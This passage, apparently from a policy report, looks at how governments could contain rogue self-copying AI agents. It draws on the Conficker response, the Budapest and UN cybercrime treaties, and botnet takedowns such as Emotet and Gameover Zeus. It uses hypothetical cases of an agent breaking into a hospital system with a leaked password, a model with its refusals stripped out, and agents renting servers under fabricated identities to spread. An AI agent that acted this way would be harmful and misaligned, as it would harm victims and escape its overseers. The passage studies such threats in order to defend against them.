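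They needed help from the registries that run top-level domains, which are web address endings such as .com or .br. The first version of Conficker used five of these and the second used eight, including China's .cn. Members of the group had worried about asking China, but the Chinese authorities agreed quickly. Sharing data between China and the United States later caused friction.

Conficker's author then made the defenders' job much harder. A version discovered in late February was set to generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, across about 110 endings, most of them belonging to countries. The group had less than three weeks to win over registries in more than 100 countries, and ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all of them. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's own account, says some contact details were wrong and some registries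 would not act without a court order. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Even one day's delay could matter, because there would be a new list of addresses every day.

A single registry that didn't take part could have undone the work of all the rest. If the addresses were spread evenly, each registry had about 450 of the 50,000 generated each day. Each infected machine tried 500 of the 50,000. By registering all 450 at one uncooperative registry, the malware's author could have reached about 99% of the machines in a day, assuming they picked their 500 at random. This is very close to a pure weakest-link problem, and ICANN's staff doubted that every registry would take part in time.

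The effort went better than the Texas experiments might suggest. The great majority of the country registries cooperated, though a few replied that blocking the addresses would break domestic rules. The Rendon Group reports that the working group blocked the addresses on 1 April. Unlike the students, the registries could communicate, and ICANN gave each one a list of what to block. Blocking also took fairly little work, at least at first, but some registries later said they would stop because of the staff time it required.

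The failures that did occur had other causes. In March, volunteers in the working group missed a few addresses, which let more machines upgrade to the new version. Nearly a million eventually did. That version could also pass updates directly between infected machines without using a web address, and in April the malware's author used this route to install fake antivirus software. A weakest-link defence can fail because of human error or the malware's design, as well as because a country doesn't cooperate.

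The group did all this without knowing who had written the worm. The first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, and some researchers suspected a state, but registries could block the addresses the worm would use the next day without settling who was behind it. Nobody had to admit fault before helping. Governments contributed little as institutions, and one member described the American government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

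### Six years of cleaning up

Blocking the addresses cut the worm off from its author but did not remove it from anyone's computer. The working group considered clean-up its biggest failure. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured how quickly 62 countries got rid of the infections. They used logs from early 2009 to late 2014 of infected machines trying to contact the seized addresses, which the defenders had pointed at their own servers. At the end of that period, nearly a million machines were still infected.

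In the median country, the number of Conficker infections fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. It fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers with infected machines, but they cleaned up no faster than other countries. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so its victims were slower than the average user to replace their computers.

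This probably understates what a government could do against a live threat. Conficker's author had abandoned it, and providers may have seen little reason to spend money on infections they thought were harmless. The infections were not harmless, since 15% of the network addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs. Staff at the German centre also told the researchers that much of the country's response happened before the centre opened.

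The countries differed far more in how many machines the worm infected in the first place. Peak infections ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers to more than 1%. After allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, Asghari and colleagues could explain 78% of this variation with two measures, a country's level of digital development and its rate of software piracy. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy, other things being equal. Users of pirated software often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing their copy. But a high peak did not mean a slow clean-up, as Belarus had a peak well above the median and the fastest decline of all.

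The weakest-link model therefore fits Conficker's clean-up less well than it fits the blocking of the worm's addresses. Infections fell in every country studied, and slow countries did not stop the others from making progress. Once a computer was patched, the worm could not enter through the flaw it relied on, no matter how many machines abroad were still infected. But in the worked example, copies arriving from the weak country always find new machines to enter.

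AI agents could be closer to the worked example than Conficker was. Conficker had a short, fixed list of ways into a computer, and its author had to write a new version to add another. An agent that can find its own flaws to exploit may get into machines patched against earlier attacks. In experiments so far, though, agents have mostly exploited weaknesses that researchers planted for them. Strong countries can largely protect themselves if good patching keeps later copies out. Otherwise, they will depend on the weakest country for as long as agents survive there.

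### If the agents need scarce chips

The size of the agents matters as much as their skill. The largest AI models need many specialised chips working together, and most of these chips are in data centres in a few countries. If a rogue agent can run only on that hardware, containment depends on the least able of the countries that have it. A country with no large data centres may still be attacked by the agents, but they cannot run there.

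Cooperation would be easier in some ways with only four or five governments, because they can watch each other closely. In the Texas experiments, pairs who stayed together succeeded where large groups failed. The governments' data centres also belong to identifiable companies with electricity bills and customer records. But each government would have an effective veto, and some of them are rivals.

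If agents can run on cheap rented servers or household devices, containment would again depend on almost every country. Efficiency also tends to improve, so an agent that needs a data centre one year may need much less hardware a few years later. If governments plan only around large data centres, their arrangement could be out of date by the time they need it.

### Helping weak states and isolating shelters

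If containment depends on the weakest country, rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for its defences. In the worked example, raising removal by six percentage points in the weakest country turned growth into decline, while raising it by 30 points in each of the other 49 did not. The benefit lasts only until another country becomes the weakest, so donors would need to keep checking which country that is.

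Conficker is a reason to spend much of the money before an outbreak. Asghari and colleagues recommend helping countries develop their digital capabilities and having security updates install by default, including on unlicensed software. Their evidence is a correlation, and digital development is also correlated with wealth and much else. But automatic updates work without a user reading a warning or a provider making a call. In the example, automatic updates would lower the 10% growth rate rather than raise the 5% removal rate.

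Aid during an outbreak would have to last. In the Texas experiments, players who chose the highest effort while it was free dropped to the lowest soon after the cost came back. The Conficker volunteers complained of burnout within months, and Piscitello warned that a response built on goodwill might not be sustainable. A donor that stopped paying on day 20 of the worked example would be leaving when the number of copies was at its lowest, with 93% of them gone.

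Reassurance and money for technicians don't work on a government that shelters agents on purpose, perhaps because the agents mostly damage its rivals. Such a government does not want the shared benefit. Other countries can try to change its mind through pressure, or filter traffic from its networks. Filtering would delay the spread; if it stopped nine out of ten copies leaving the weak country in the example, arrivals elsewhere would take about 47 days to climb back to their earlier level. A sheltering government also puts its own computers at risk, since nobody controls the agents it is protecting.

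If a country removes 5% of its copies a day, outsiders cannot tell from that rate whether it is unable or unwilling to do more. The difference affects what would help and what the country owes its neighbours under the disputed duty of due diligence. Other countries can learn more at little expense by offering technicians and equipment, because a government that only lacks capacity has a reason to accept. A refusal does not prove unwillingness, however, since a weak state may keep foreign investigators out of its networks for fear of spying.

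## What can police and prosecutors do together under the cybercrime treaties?

A government that keeps foreign investigators out of its networks may still let its own police collect evidence for a foreign case. Two treaties set out how this cooperation works. The Budapest Convention of 2001 has been in force since 2004, while the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, still needs ratifications to take effect. Their negotiators had human criminals in mind, so some provisions fit cases involving a rogue AI agent much better than others.

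### How the Budapest Convention works

The *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. It obliges each party to make certain acts crimes under its own law, including entering a computer without right, intercepting private data, damaging data, seriously hindering a system, and supplying tools for these purposes.

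Each party must also give its police certain powers. The quickest is the preservation order, which requires whoever holds data to keep it intact for up to 90 days while investigators seek authority to read it. A production order requires a company to hand data over. Search powers let police copy data on a machine in their own country, remove it or block access to it.

Suppose Canadian police trace an intruder to a rented server in Finland, which is also a party. The case would normally go like this:

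1. The Canadians call Finland's contact point in the 24/7 network. Every party must keep one available day and night.
2. Finnish authorities order the hosting company to preserve the data for at least 60 days, which gives Canada time to make a formal request.
3. If the records show that the intruder came through a third country, Finland tells Canada which provider carried the traffic there, so that the Canadians can call the next contact point.
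4. Canada sends the formal request, and the Finnish authorities decide whether to obtain the data and hand it over.

The fourth step is mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state collects evidence for another's criminal case. It usually takes far longer than the other steps.

Under Article 32, the Canadians can access data on the Finnish server directly only if it is publicly available or someone with the authority to disclose it has voluntarily agreed to share it. For anything else, they have to go through Finland. A marketing firm can consent by giving the police access to a server it rents, but if an agent has rented a second server under a fabricated identity, there is no real customer to ask for consent.

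A Second Additional Protocol, open for signature since May 2022, would shorten the process. Police could directly order a foreign provider to identify an account holder, and in an emergency they could get stored data through the contact points without a formal request. An emergency means a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, so an attack on a hospital might qualify but the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal would not. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists 52 signatories but only four ratifications (Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica), and the protocol needs five to enter into force.

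### Who joined and who stayed out

The Budapest Convention had 82 parties in July 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). They include the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Brazil, Nigeria, the Philippines and most of Europe. Ireland and South Africa have signed but not ratified it, and another 13 countries, including South Korea, Mexico and Kenya, have been invited to join. A country that did not help negotiate the treaty can join only if the existing parties agree to invite it.

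Russia helped prepare the treaty but was the only member of the Council of Europe that never signed it. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, an explainer by an independent Russian news outlet, recounts that Russian officials thought Article 32 infringed their country's sovereignty. They read it as permission for foreign police to access Russian computers. Alexander Seger, who used to run the secretariat of the treaty's committee, has called that a misreading. China did not help draft the treaty, has voiced similar worries about sovereignty, and preferred to negotiate at the UN.

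Brazil also once objected to the treaty because it saw it as biased towards the West and had had no say in the text, according to EU Cyber Direct, a European research project on cyber diplomacy. But it began to join in 2019 and is now a party.

Some countries outside the convention have copied its contents. According to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, 134 states have offences that largely match the convention's. This helps with ordinary hacking cases, because police are more willing to act on a foreign request when they recognise the crime.

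### The UN convention

The UN treaty grew out of a Russian alternative to the Budapest Convention. Meduza traces it to July 2016, when Russia presented a draft at a forum for security chiefs in St Petersburg, sponsored by its security service, the FSB. Russia took a text to the UN in 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. The United States and the European Union's members voted against. Russia wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but the final text deals mostly with hacking, fraud and sexual abuse online. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December 2024.

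Much of the UN Convention against Cybercrime follows the Budapest Convention, including the hacking offences, data preservation rules and 24/7 contact network. Any state can join without an invitation. Seventy-one states and the European Union signed it in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025.

The UN treaty database's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* listed 79 signatories in July 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* adds 16 more up to 25 September. The table combines both lists.

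| Region | Signatories by 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Africa (25) | Algeria, Angola, Botswana, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Djibouti, Egypt, Gabon, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, Libya, Madagascar, Mali, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Tanzania, Togo, Uganda, Zimbabwe |
| Asia and the Middle East (26) | Azerbaijan, Brunei, Cambodia, China, India, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Maldives, North Korea, Palestine, Philippines, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan, Thailand, Timor-Leste, Türkiye, Uzbekistan, Vietnam, Yemen |
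| Europe (24 states and the EU) | Albania, Austria, Belarus, Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Russia, San Marino, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom, European Union |
| Americas (14) | Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Jamaica, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Uruguay, Venezuela |
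| Oceania (5) | Australia, Fiji, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea |

The UN Cybercrime Convention has 95 signatories by one count, while *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) put the number at 96 on 4 December. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and until then nobody can demand help under it. Russia planned to send it to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations that it had not yet published.

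The United States has not signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime, so it and China have neither treaty in common. Most of the leading AI models come from these two countries. For a case between them, they would have to rely on a bilateral legal assistance agreement from 2000.

### Objections and replies

Rights groups fear that the UN convention will help repressive governments pursue their critics abroad. Governments can use it to request electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum penalty of at least four years in prison. A government could therefore bring an offence within the treaty by setting a long enough sentence, and some punish political criticism or homosexuality with sentences that long. Technology companies also worry that the treaty could lead to the prosecution of security researchers, who enter systems without permission to find flaws.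 The treaty allows states to limit the hacking offence to people with a dishonest purpose, but does not require them to.

Supporters reply that a state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to think the real purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Another clause rules out any reading of the treaty that permits the suppression of human rights. Iran tried to have that clause deleted in the last negotiating session and lost by 102 votes to 23. These protections depend on the government that receives the request, which can still hand over the data if it sympathises with the requesting government.

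Governments also disagree over how much say outside groups should have. In January 2026 they failed to agree on rules for admitting these groups to the treaty's future conferences, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026).

Talks on a protocol that would add crimes to the convention are due in January 2027, and some proposals concern AI. Russia has proposed an offence of criminal use of AI, along with a catch-all offence for other harmful acts committed through computer systems. China wants to make it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI, and to make some service providers liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using their services. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before adding new crimes. Anjum and Abdalla say the convention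 already covers crimes committed with AI because it is technologically neutral.

They are right about a criminal who sends an agent to steal. The case of a rogue agent is more likely to be a real gap in the law, because the guilty mind is missing, and a new offence of *using* AI would not change that.

### Who commits the crime?

In the earlier example, a Polish marketing firm asks an agent for a list of hospital suppliers, and the agent logs in to a Canadian hospital's computer system with a leaked password. This is access without right, but both treaties define that offence as intentional. Courts cannot convict a model, so prosecutors need a person who acted with intent.

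The firm's employee intended to get a list, and the programmer in Brazil intended to remove the model's refusals and publish the result. Publishing a hacking tool can be an offence, but the Budapest Convention's provision covers tools designed or adapted primarily for such crimes, and the supplier must intend their criminal use. A general-purpose model with its refusals removed probably falls outside it. The South Korean developer is even further removed from the break-in.

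Prosecuting a company instead of a person does not get around this. Budapest requires parties to hold companies liable when a manager commits an offence for the company's benefit, or when poor supervision lets someone under the company's authority commit one. In both cases, a person has committed a crime. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, said in an article quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, the company would be liable for what the employee did, but that the law treats an agent very differently.

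The size of the gap depends on the country, because the treaties leave the meaning of "intentionally" to national law. In Germany and many countries with similar legal systems, a person who sees that a result is possible and accepts it can count as intending it. A deployer who knew that an agent tended to try stolen passwords, and ran it anyway, might be guilty there. Azerbaijan's reservation to the UN treaty defines the access offence more narrowly, limiting it to people who get past security measures with the intent to obtain data or some other dishonest or criminal intent.

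American law is unsettled. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doubts that a criminal case over the Hugging Face breach would succeed, since the company or individual would have to be "at least reckless", by which he means substantially certain that the crime would happen and going ahead anyway. Law firms cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say no court has decided how to establish intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion. In August 2026 a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a computer-crime claim against Perplexity, whose agents had entered customers' private Amazon accounts. But those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on an agent that nobody sent.

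Intent can also arise after an incident has begun. A firm that learns its agent is inside a hospital's system and leaves it running can no longer plead ignorance, and in many countries it could be prosecuted. If the agent has an operator, a prompt warning from the victim therefore gives that operator a strong legal reason to switch it off.

In December 2024 the committee of parties to the Budapest Convention decided to set up a working group on AI. The group's questions, listed in the Council of Europe's *T-CY Working Group on artificial intelligence* (2025), include how intent, liability and negligence apply to offences committed using AI. The committee later extended the group's mandate and asked for a final study at its meeting in October 2026.

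### Evidence without a suspect, or without a crime

Police do not need a suspect to use the treaties. They often open investigations into persons unknown, and a preservation request under the Budapest Convention must describe the offence, the facts and the data, but need not name a suspect. This suits cases involving a rogue agent fairly well, because an investigator can trace the agent from server to server without knowing whether a person, a company or nobody is behind it.

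The absence of a crime is a more serious obstacle because the treaties' powers are for specific criminal investigations and proceedings. A government cannot use them just to study an outbreak or clean up infected machines.

In practice, this difficulty may not arise until late in a case. When a hospital finds an intruder in its records, local police have good reason to suspect a criminal, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, so they can properly request data and begin exchanging it. The legal basis for this cooperation weakens once the evidence suggests that nobody intended the intrusion, even if copies of the agent are still running. A developer that quickly and truthfully reports an accident could therefore make it harder for police to compel evidence about it from abroad. Police could still investigate whether the report was true and whether anyone had been reckless, but they could not continue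 indefinitely after answering those questions.

A new offence, such as the one Australia is considering for careless developers, would help police and prosecutors cooperate. The Budapest Convention's evidence powers apply to any crime with electronic evidence, so they would cover a newly created offence. The UN treaty's powers would cover it only if the maximum penalty were at least four years in prison.

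Australia would then face the dual criminality rule, under which a state helps only if the conduct would also be a crime under its own law. This is rarely a problem for ordinary hacking, because many countries have similar offences and the test under the Budapest Convention is the conduct rather than its legal label. But failing to supervise an AI model is not yet a crime in most places. If Australia asked the United States for a developer's logs in such a case, it might get only what the company chose to give. It could probably still have the logs preserved, since the Convention generally does not allow a party to require dual criminality for preservation.

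The treaty also lets police pass on what they have found without waiting for a request, which is known as spontaneous information. The committee issued guidance on it in June 2025. This may be the most useful provision in an outbreak. If Finnish police found an agent's list of targets while investigating their own case, they could send it straight to a dozen other parties, and no foreign prosecutor would have to prove anything first. But sharing is voluntary, and a government in a dispute with its neighbour may choose not to share with it.

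### Absent countries and refused requests

The five countries in the example show how easily a case can fall outside both treaties.

| Country | Role in the incident | Budapest Convention | UN convention, late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Developer | Invited to join | Not signed |
| Brazil | Modifier | Party | Signed |
| Poland | Deployer | Party | Signed |
| Singapore | Hosting company | Neither party nor invited | Not signed |
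| Canada | Victim | Party | Signed |

Canada can use the Budapest Convention with Poland and Brazil, but the server it most urgently needs to reach is in Singapore, which has no duty under either cybercrime treaty to respond to urgent requests at any hour or to preserve the disk. Canada can still ask for help through Interpol, the international police organisation, or under Singapore's own law on assisting foreign prosecutors, and Singapore might well agree.

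Under the Budapest Convention, a state may refuse a request if it considers the offence political, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. That wording is broad enough to cover many requests about AI. For example, a government that treats a leading laboratory's model weights and test logs as matters of national security could refuse to share them without breaching the treaty. A state may also postpone its help to protect its own investigation.

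A request for assistance is a fairly gentle way to approach a foreign government, because the requesting state treats the incident as the work of some person or company and the other state as a partner in finding out who. Canada could send one to Poland without accusing Poland of anything. For the same reason, a request is little use when the victim suspects the foreign government itself. A refusal would also be hard to interpret, because a state hiding its own operation and a state protecting its companies' secrets could give the same reason for refusing.

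### Requests that take months, agents that take hours

The best evidence on response times predates much of today's cloud computing. In 2013, a US presidential review group put the average for requests to the United States at about ten months. The committee of parties to the Budapest Convention assessed mutual legal assistance in 2014 and found that replies normally took six to 24 months, and that police abandoned many requests and therefore many investigations. Both figures cover all sorts of cases, including many that nobody treated as urgent, and countries can respond much faster when they want to.

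| Action | Time |
|---|---|
| An agent sets up a new copy of a model, in the experiments by Air and colleagues | 30 to 60 minutes |
| A provider answers an emergency order under EU law adopted in 2023 | Up to 8 hours |
| A provider answers an ordinary order under the same law | Up to 10 days |
| A provider answers a direct order for account details under the Second Protocol | About 30 days before police may turn to other means |
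| A government obtains account details for another under the Second Protocol | Up to 45 days to serve the order, then up to 20 for the reply |
| Ordinary mutual legal assistance, by the 2014 assessment | 6 to 24 months |

Evidence that arrives after six months may help convict someone or settle a claim for damages, but it comes too late to stop the spread. The European deadlines are encouraging, but they work among states that share courts, laws and considerable trust, and only for companies that respond to orders. An agent that rents servers under false names will tend to end up with the companies that check their customers' identities least.

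The 24/7 network is the part of the system that comes closest to matching an agent's speed. Figures on how fast its contact points respond are hard to find, and whoever answers a call may lack the staff or authority to act. Just Security points out that only parties can use the network, and only for particular kinds of police cooperation. According to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026), the committee encouraged its members in June 2026 to consider whether their contact points needed more capacity for the Second Protocol's emergency work. The committee depends on voluntary contributions, and the project that pays for its meetings had funds only until January 2027.

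The Council of Europe acknowledges that very little reported cybercrime leads to a prosecution or a court decision, partly because the evidence is in foreign, shifting or unknown jurisdictions. Prosecution would be even harder with self-copying agents than with human offenders, because police would have more places to search and often nobody to charge. To stop such agents rather than build a case, police have to get servers switched off in many countries at once, which a preservation order does not do.

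## How have police forces taken down botnets across borders?

For more than a decade, police in many countries have been shutting down criminals' servers simultaneously, mostly to break up botnets. The best-documented takedowns are Gameover Zeus in 2014, Emotet in 2021, and Operation Endgame, a series that began in 2024 and was still going in November 2026. Like an outbreak of AI agents, a botnet puts unwanted software on computers all over the world. But a botnet has human owners who send it orders, and most takedown techniques work by cutting that connection.

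### How a takedown works

An infected computer regularly contacts a command server for instructions. Operators often arrange these servers in layers, so an investigator who seizes an outer server finds only a relay. Police therefore begin by mapping the whole structure, including the backups. Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners spent nearly two years mapping Emotet, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*.

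Next, police seize the servers and web domains in every country at once. If the operators keep even one working server, they can use it to give the infected computers a new address to contact. Each country needs its own legal authority for its own seizures, so much of the work is scheduling. Eurojust, the agency through which EU prosecutors cooperate, brought the authorities together to plan the June 2026 round of Operation Endgame (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). Europol, the EU's police agency, passed information between the national forces during the raids.

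After police seize the servers, the malware remains on the victims' computers, which keep requesting instructions. Police redirect these requests to their own server, known as a sinkhole. It sends no criminal commands and records the internet address of every computer that contacts it, so police can have the owners warned. Sometimes police also send the computers a file that disables or deletes the malware. Finally, they try to arrest the operators, who could otherwise build another botnet.

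### Gameover Zeus, 2014

The Gameover Zeus botnet stole banking passwords and diverted transfers, one of them worth $6.9 million. It was harder to take down than earlier botnets because its infected computers passed commands and stolen data among themselves instead of relying on a central server. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* cites estimates of 500,000 to one million infected computers, about a quarter of them in the United States.

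Private security experts looked for weaknesses in the software that would let investigators redirect the infected computers. According to *Deputy Attorney General James Cole Delivers Remarks at Press Conference*, a federal court then issued two orders, a criminal one to identify those computers and a civil one to set up a substitute server for them to contact. Police from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Ukraine took part alongside the Americans. The United States passed the victims' addresses to computer emergency teams abroad.

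About six weeks later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all active infected computers were contacting only the substitute server. The number of infected computers fell 31% in a month, from 200,407 in early June to 137,863 on 7 July, according to CRN's *DOJ: Cryptolocker Trojan Is Now Out Of Commission*. At the rate of the median country in the Conficker study, the same drop would have taken nearly ten months, so owners and internet providers can evidently clean up infected computers much faster when the threat is active and in the news.

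The gang recovered quickly too. *Feds declare big win over Cryptolocker ransomware* reported that the gang was distributing new malware by mid-July, although it had not regained control of the original botnet.

### Emotet, 2021

The operators of the Emotet botnet infected computers through email attachments and sold access to other criminals, including ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment. In January 2021 authorities in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took over the botnet's several hundred servers, as described in Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

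Dutch police took the decisive step against Emotet. CyberScoop's *FBI leaned on Dutch cops' hacking in Emotet disruption* reports that the FBI had tracked Emotet since 2017 but could not reach its servers alone, whereas Dutch police had legal powers to hack into them. Emotet's software periodically downloaded updates, so police replaced the malware on servers in their own territory with a file they had written, and infected computers around the world downloaded it as an ordinary update. The file cut the computers off from the criminals at once and was set to uninstall Emotet on 25 April. Hasherezade and Segura, who analysed it for the security firm Malwarebytes, thought the three-month delay might be meant to give system administrators time to look for other infections. The file did not remove any other malware that Emotet had already let in.

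The number of computers this freed is unclear. The FBI had identified about 1.6 million that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. SecurityWeek reported that roughly one million were due to run the uninstaller. German police counted more than 50,000 systems redirected to police servers by mid-April, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The counts cover different periods and probably measure different things, but the roughly twentyfold gap between the last two is a reason not to take any takedown's headline number too literally.

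Emotet came back on 14 November 2021, 291 days after Europol announced the takedown. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites research that largely attributes the return to the Conti ransomware gang, which wanted its supplier back. The new version used different encryption. According to Lumen's *Emotet Redux* (2022), it had infected about 130,000 computers in 179 countries by March 2022 but was still much smaller than before the takedown.

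### Operation Endgame, since 2024

Operation Endgame targets the programs that ransomware gangs use to first get into a victim's network. The table's sources are Fortune (2024) for the first round, Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* for the second, Cyber Daily for the third, Eurojust for the fourth, and Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026) for the fifth.

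| Round | Countries taking part | Servers | Domains | Arrests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Denmark, France, Germany, Netherlands, Ukraine, UK, US | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | 4 |
| May 2025 | Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Netherlands, UK, US | About 300 | 650 | None, but 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | UK, US and others, with searches in Germany, Greece and the Netherlands | Over 1,025 | 20 | 1 |
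| June 2026 | Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Netherlands, UK, US | 326 | 142 | None |
| November 2026 | Bulgaria, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Moldova, Netherlands, Poland, UK, US | 235 | 257 | None |

Across these rounds, police took down nearly 2,000 servers and made five arrests. They also cleaned 681 infected websites in the latest round and recovered login details stolen from 6.4 million victims.

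Some targets have returned after takedowns. The 2025 round of Operation Endgame targeted groups that had re-emerged since the previous year, according to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*. It also targeted Qakbot, malware that an American-led operation had deleted from victims' computers in 2023. DanaBot, another target of that round, had resurfaced by November, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

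Police seized servers used by StealC, a password-stealing program, in June 2026 and then kept watching for new ones. By 12 November they had removed 102, of which Dutch police took down 80, according to Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). This work is closer to routine policing than to a single raid, and it needs staff and money all year round.

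### How long the effects last

The most careful measurements concern websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with internet traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves of domain seizures by American, British and Dutch police, using millions of attack records and the visits to the seized domains. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined an earlier seizure. The table lists these results alongside the botnet cases.

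| Takedown | Measured effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 15 attack-for-hire sites, December 2018 | No significant fall in attacks reaching victims | At least one site soon returned under a new domain |
| 49 attack-for-hire domains, December 2022 | Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% | Over half the sites returned, in a median of one day |
| 13 attack-for-hire domains, May 2023 | Little or none | All returned, in a median of two days |
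| Gameover Zeus, 2014 | Infections fell by 31% in a month | New malware from the same gang in about six weeks |
| Emotet, 2021 | Botnet offline | 291 days |

A site can return within a day without regaining its traffic. The sites that returned after the 2022 seizures had 80–90% fewer visitors, probably because customers could not find them or no longer trusted them. Some operators left the business. But Vu and colleagues found that the seizures affected the total number of attacks for about six weeks at most.

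I think these sites and Emotet fared differently because their operators lost different things. An attack-for-hire business that loses its domain can register another and connect it to the same equipment. Emotet's operators lost their command servers and control of the infected computers, and it takes time to infect hundreds of thousands of new ones. Fear of arrest may also have delayed Emotet's return, since Ukrainian police had identified two suspects. European officials who took part told Wilde and Landi (2024), in *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, that they had expected Emotet to return within months, so they considered almost a year without it a success. They were judging their own work, but the interruption did spare many potential victims.

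It is surprisingly hard to show that arrests make a takedown's effects last longer. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed three malware networks through takedowns in late 2015, using download records from 12 million users of security software. Dridex expanded while police were redirecting its traffic, and Dorkbot's activity dipped only briefly. Upatre's activity fell sharply after arrests and seizures in Moscow, but the raid had targeted the makers of Dyre, a different program that Upatre installed, so the researchers could not tell whether the raid caused the fall. An earlier study they cite found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, and that those involving seizures worked best in the long run.

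### Where cooperation stopped

Police need help from the country where a server is located to shut it down and from the country where its operator lives to make an arrest, and these are often different countries. When Emotet returned, most of its command servers were in the United States and Germany, followed by France, Brazil, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia, Canada, Britain and India. A coalition without Russia or China could therefore reach most of the command servers.

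Police found it harder to arrest the people behind the Gameover Zeus botnet than to dismantle it. When the United States announced the operation, it charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a 30-year-old from the Russian town of Anapa, with helping to run the botnet. Prosecutors described a gang based in Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine's police joined the operation, but Russia's did not, and Russia does not extradite its own citizens. Bogachev was still at large when *Hacker ring dismantled after stealing $100 million* (Kopytoff, 2014) reported the charges. The United States later offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, but no arrest is publicly known. The American announcement blamed the gang, not the Russian government, so the lack of an arrest did not stop a dozen countries from dismantling the botnet together.

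Russia once acted against ransomware criminals at the United States' request. In 2021 President Biden pressed President Putin to deal with such gangs, and the two governments began expert talks. On 14 January 2022 Russia's FSB announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 members of REvil, the group behind attacks on the meat company JBS and the software firm Kaseya. The FSB said it had acted on American information and had told the Americans the results. Many observers doubted Russia's motives because its troops were massing on Ukraine's border.

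The invasion began less than six weeks later. In April a Russian official said the United States had closed the channel for these talks. The Russian prosecutions continued, but mainly over stolen payment cards rather than the attacks on American companies. A court sentenced four of the defendants to prison in 2024. In 2025 four others received five-year sentences but were released because of the time they had already served.

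In another REvil case, full cooperation between governments led to a conviction. In October 2021, Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who had carried out the Kaseya attack. Poland extradited him to the United States in March 2022, and an American court sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison.

The REvil arrests suggest that rivals can cooperate against criminals when their leaders want something from each other. They also show that such cooperation is fragile when it depends on the overall relationship between the countries. Joint disruption operations were more durable in these years, but mostly among allies, who did not need Russia's cooperation.

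### Changing computers in another country

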